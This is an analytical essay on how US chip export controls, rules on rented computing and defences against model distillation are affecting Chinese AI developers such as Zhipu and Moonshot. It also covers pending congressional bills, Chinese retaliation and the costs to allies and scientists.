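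Zhipu missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. One person familiar with the matter blamed this partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. Zhipu still hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the same person said the computing rule could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to grow to twelve or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Its next big model, Kimi K4, would then arrive around mid-2027, and computing power inside China couldn't fill the gap, according to 陳 (2026), in *路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期*.

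Two people told Reuters that the model had missed its release date, which was easy to check because it wasn't out. The explanation for the delay rests on one anonymous source. Large models are often late for ordinary reasons, and a company with a late model may find it convenient to blame Washington. Moonshot's twelve-month figure is a forecast that assumes a complete loss of foreign computing, which the rule doesn't impose. Existing data centres have until February to obtain licences, and a Chinese customer can still rent the equivalent of about 750 H100s from a foreign operator without a licence.

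The rule was a week old when Reuters published, so it can hardly explain why Zhipu was already missing a deadline. That leaves one delay, which a source blames partly on distillation safeguards, and one forecast about computing. Both are consistent with the measures working, but neither can show that they work better together.

Statements from named companies are somewhat firmer evidence, because investors can hold the companies to them. Tencent said in November that its next model would be late, and Alibaba said its cloud growth would slow over the coming year and return to its earlier pace in 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, blames American chip curbs for the slowdown in Chinese model development.

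Moonshot is already looking for ways around both measures. Constantin (2026), citing Reuters, reports in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* that the company now copies Google's and Meta's models because OpenAI's and Anthropic's have become harder to copy. It is also trying to rent more computing power in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Zhipu has partly opened its own data centre, which runs on Chinese chips. As a stopgap, it released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that it says performs like a model three or four times as large.

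A company that takes the fastest route can be expected to switch to the next fastest when the first is closed, so the measure slows it only by the difference between the two. If answers from Google's and Meta's models are nearly as useful as Claude's, defences at Anthropic and OpenAI will slow it little until Google and Meta have equally good ones. The same applies to renting chips in Europe, although the new rule also covers that above its threshold.

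Even if Moonshot's interval did double, the effect on its lag would depend on how it used the extra time. If K4 turned out to be the same model six months late, Moonshot would be six months further behind. Suppose instead that every new Kimi is two months behind the American leaders on the day it comes out. The lag then grows until the next release, and its average is

2 + 6 ÷ 2 = 5 months, with a release every six months

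2 + 12 ÷ 2 = 8 months, with a release every twelve months

Smaller updates in between, like Kimi K3.1 Pro, would lower both figures, so a doubling would probably delay Moonshot by about three to six months. That is a long delay, given that most estimates of the whole gap are between three and eight months.

### What Congress is about to pass

On 9 December 2026 Congress was on track to pass three new export control bills within days. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that the House had put the AI Overwatch Act, the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act, which concerns tracking chips, into its final version of the annual defence bill. Neither chamber had held a final vote, and the president would still have to sign. But Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves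 to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*), so a measure attached to it has an unusually good chance of becoming law. A year earlier, however, Nvidia led a lobbying effort, with White House support, that got a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, removed.

The AI Overwatch Act would bar the sale of Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. The January 2026 policy already excludes those chips from its easier licensing, so the act would mainly prevent the administration from reversing that decision. This would have some value, given how often the rules changed in 2025, but it wouldn't make chips much harder to buy than they are today, because the government could still approve H200 sales case by case.

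The MATCH Act would change more, because Chinese chipmakers can still buy ASML's immersion DUV machines, which SMIC needs for Huawei's processors. A developer that copies also needs chips, and more and more of them will come from Chinese factories, so the Act would matter most towards the end of the decade. The Act seems to gain nothing in the model above only because the model leaves out this need for chips and counts just the delay to building, which is already the slowest route. China would keep the machines it already has, but they would become harder to keep running without ASML's parts and engineers.

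None of the three bills does much about copying. FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group, published a coalition letter in June that asked for all three and for two more measures, a law on remote access to American chips and penalties for distillation attacks. The three bills now advancing all concern hardware. Preventing distillation therefore depends on developers' own defences and any sanctions the Treasury and the Commerce Department decide to use, and the rule on rented chips has no new law to support it.

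Ryan Fedasiuk's August 2026 plan first addresses the copying of AI models through distillation. He wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or a similar independent body, to learn to verify distillation attacks itself, because the evidence so far has come from the companies that say they are victims. The government would then sanction developers that used fraud and put the middlemen who resell access on the Entity List. Fedasiuk insists that only theft, never technical success, should trigger these penalties. He admits that a determined laboratory will work through third countries, as chip smugglers do, and hopes only to make copying slower, more expensive and smaller in scale.

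Fedasiuk's other two proposals wouldn't slow China. AI services in the United States would have to disclose which model they are built on, and the government would support American open-weight models, partly through advance orders from the Pentagon. China would gain less from copying, since a copied model wins fewer users if a good American one is also free. These measures would be expensive. Fedasiuk cites an estimate of $2.6 billion over six years for a national pool of AI research computing, which doesn't include any money for open models.

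Other plans are far broader. ITIF's *Mobilizing for Techno-Economic War, Part 2* (2026), from another Washington think tank, makes more than 100 recommendations on China's access to knowledge and finance, allied factories in China, and competition in other countries' markets. Agencies already short of inspectors seem unlikely to carry out a hundred measures well. If only the fastest route matters at any one time, most of the measures would also have no effect until the government had dealt with that route.

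Charles Sun, in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* (2026), thinks that all such plans miss the reason Chinese companies want American technology so badly. Chinese cities compete to subsidise AI developers, and some pay more to those that use Chinese chips. One development zone in Beijing refunds 40% of the bill for computing on Chinese chips and 30% for computing on others. In the loop Sun describes, chip controls push companies towards subsidised domestic computing, which ties them more closely to the state's goals and so gives them more reason to acquire capability any way they can. He argues that closing one channel redirects the demand to another.

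Moonshot's turn to Google and Meta suggests that the redirection is real. The subsidies look too small to drive it, at least for the leading developers. Sun says the Beijing scheme is capped at 20 million yuan (about $2.8 million) per company. According to 陳, The Information reported that Moonshot had cancelled one $150 million deal for Blackwell computing in Indonesia. Developers at that level would want better models under any subsidy scheme. Sun also says the loop holds only while Chinese chips are good enough to train competitive models. If Moonshot's domestic supply can't replace what it rents abroad, that condition may be close to failing.

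### Lost sales and uneven rules among allies

A simple case shows how lost Chinese sales could reduce research, as the critics expect. Suppose a toolmaker earns 30% of its revenue in China and spends 15% of its revenue on research. If it loses all its Chinese customers and wants to keep the same research budget, it must spend

15 ÷ 70 ≈ 21%

of what is left. If it stays at 15%, research falls by 30%. Shareholders may accept the first course for a year or two, but probably not for ever.

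Sales lost to export controls are easy to document, but the research they would have funded is much harder to observe. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*, which covers events up to late 2023, found significant revenue losses at some American equipment makers and treated harm to their research as a long-term risk.

Defenders of the controls reply that American companies were going to lose much of the Chinese market anyway. FDD Action argued at an April 2026 briefing, where Fedasiuk was one of the speakers, that China's drive for self-reliance began before the controls. The critics' own evidence supports this up to a point. CSIS dates China's main state investment fund for chips to 2014 and says Beijing has long pressed domestic buyers to drop American chips. It also concludes that there is "no way back", because Chinese buyers no longer trust the United States as a supplier. If that is right, repealing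 the controls would win back only part of the lost sales. But the controls probably sped up that drive. In CSIS's later paper, Shivakumar and his co-authors say that Beijing used to put most of its money into factories, assuming it could keep buying foreign technology, and that it now spends heavily on chip research too.

Export controls cost American companies most where allies don't adopt similar ones. In 2023, CSIS found that Japan required licences for 23 types of chipmaking technology but had no equivalent of the Entity List and didn't name China as a country of concern. The Dutch controls covered only a few products. An American toolmaker could therefore lose an order to a Japanese one with no gain in security, because the Chinese factory would still get its machine.

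The MATCH Act is meant to end this, and American toolmakers would then compete on more equal terms. But the Dutch and Japanese governments would give up their companies' sales under American pressure, for a policy they didn't design. American jurisdiction over foreign machines depends on their use of American parts and technology, which gives foreign suppliers a reason to use less of both. If enough of them did, later American rules would cover fewer machines.

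The November rule has started to affect countries that rent out chips. Asian data centres are approaching American customers to replace Chinese ones, according to The Business Times, and by late November the price of renting an Nvidia B300 had fallen 7% in under a month, from $7.72 an hour to $7.19, though there may be other reasons for the fall. The Financial Times, cited by 陳, reported that Nvidia had asked its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. Most data centres there have nothing to do with smuggling, but their owners now have reason to question how reliable American supplies are. Businesses in allied countries were given a similar reason in June, when the order on Anthropic's models cut them off overnight.

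### Chinese retaliation

China first responded to the 2022 controls in 2023. In May it barred operators of key infrastructure from buying products from the American memory maker Micron, which it said had failed a security review. In July it began to require export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and optical equipment. In August Intel gave up a $5.4 billion purchase of the Israeli chipmaker Tower because Chinese regulators hadn't approved it, as CSIS recounts. Chinese officials could hurt companies that had little to do with the original dispute, including Tower, which wasn't American.

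Later rounds of retaliation followed American measures more closely. On 3 December 2024, a day after Washington announced its control on high-bandwidth memory, Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In October 2025, ten days after the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the Entity List to affiliates, Beijing announced much wider controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets for cars, missiles and many other products. Both governments then suspended their new measures. The affiliates rule is still suspended, so in this case retaliation seems to have deprived the United States of a control, in addition to any harm it did to American factories.

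A defender can answer that China could restrict these exports in any trade dispute, with or without chip controls. Restricting them also weakens China's leverage over time. Gallium is mostly a by-product of refining aluminium, and other countries can extract it if the price is high enough and they expect Chinese supplies to stay unreliable. Critics make the same argument about chip controls, that a cut-off gives the customer a reason to make the product at home. But new refineries and magnet factories take years to build, and until they exist Beijing can inflict economic harm in response to each new American rule. When lawmakers moved in July 2026 to put the three chip bills into the defence bill, Beijing called the bills a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

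### The cost to scientists

Protecting knowledge requires monitoring the people who have it, and the United States has done this badly before. In November 2018 the Justice Department started the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage. Many of its cases against academics concerned Chinese ties that they hadn't disclosed on grant forms, with no evidence that they had passed on secrets. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in September 2021, and prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2022. The department ended the programme the next month and acknowledged that it had created an impression of bias against people with ties to China.

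Such campaigns could drive away the people America most needs to keep. Sun cites a figure that about 47% of the world's top AI researchers in 2022 had taken their first degree in China. He thinks policies to attract and retain them would limit China in a way that further chip rules cannot. Beijing wants them back. CSIS describes a recruitment programme, Qiming, that succeeded the Thousand Talents Plan and offers experts from sensitive fields housing subsidies and large signing bonuses. CXMT and the EUV laboratory in Shenzhen both depended on experienced engineers from abroad. An innocent engineer who leaves California for China because of an investigation takes the same tacit knowledge as one bribed by a recruiter, so a campaign meant to slow copying could help China develop its own technology faster.

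Defenders of tougher enforcement can cite Linwei Ding, who copied Google's files, and the large sums that CXMT paid its recruits. Those cases are good reasons for companies to log who copies files and to restrict access to the most valuable ones, but much weaker reasons to select suspects by origin. The engineers accused of taking Samsung's recipe to CXMT were South Koreans who had spent years at Samsung, so a search for employees with Chinese backgrounds would have missed them.
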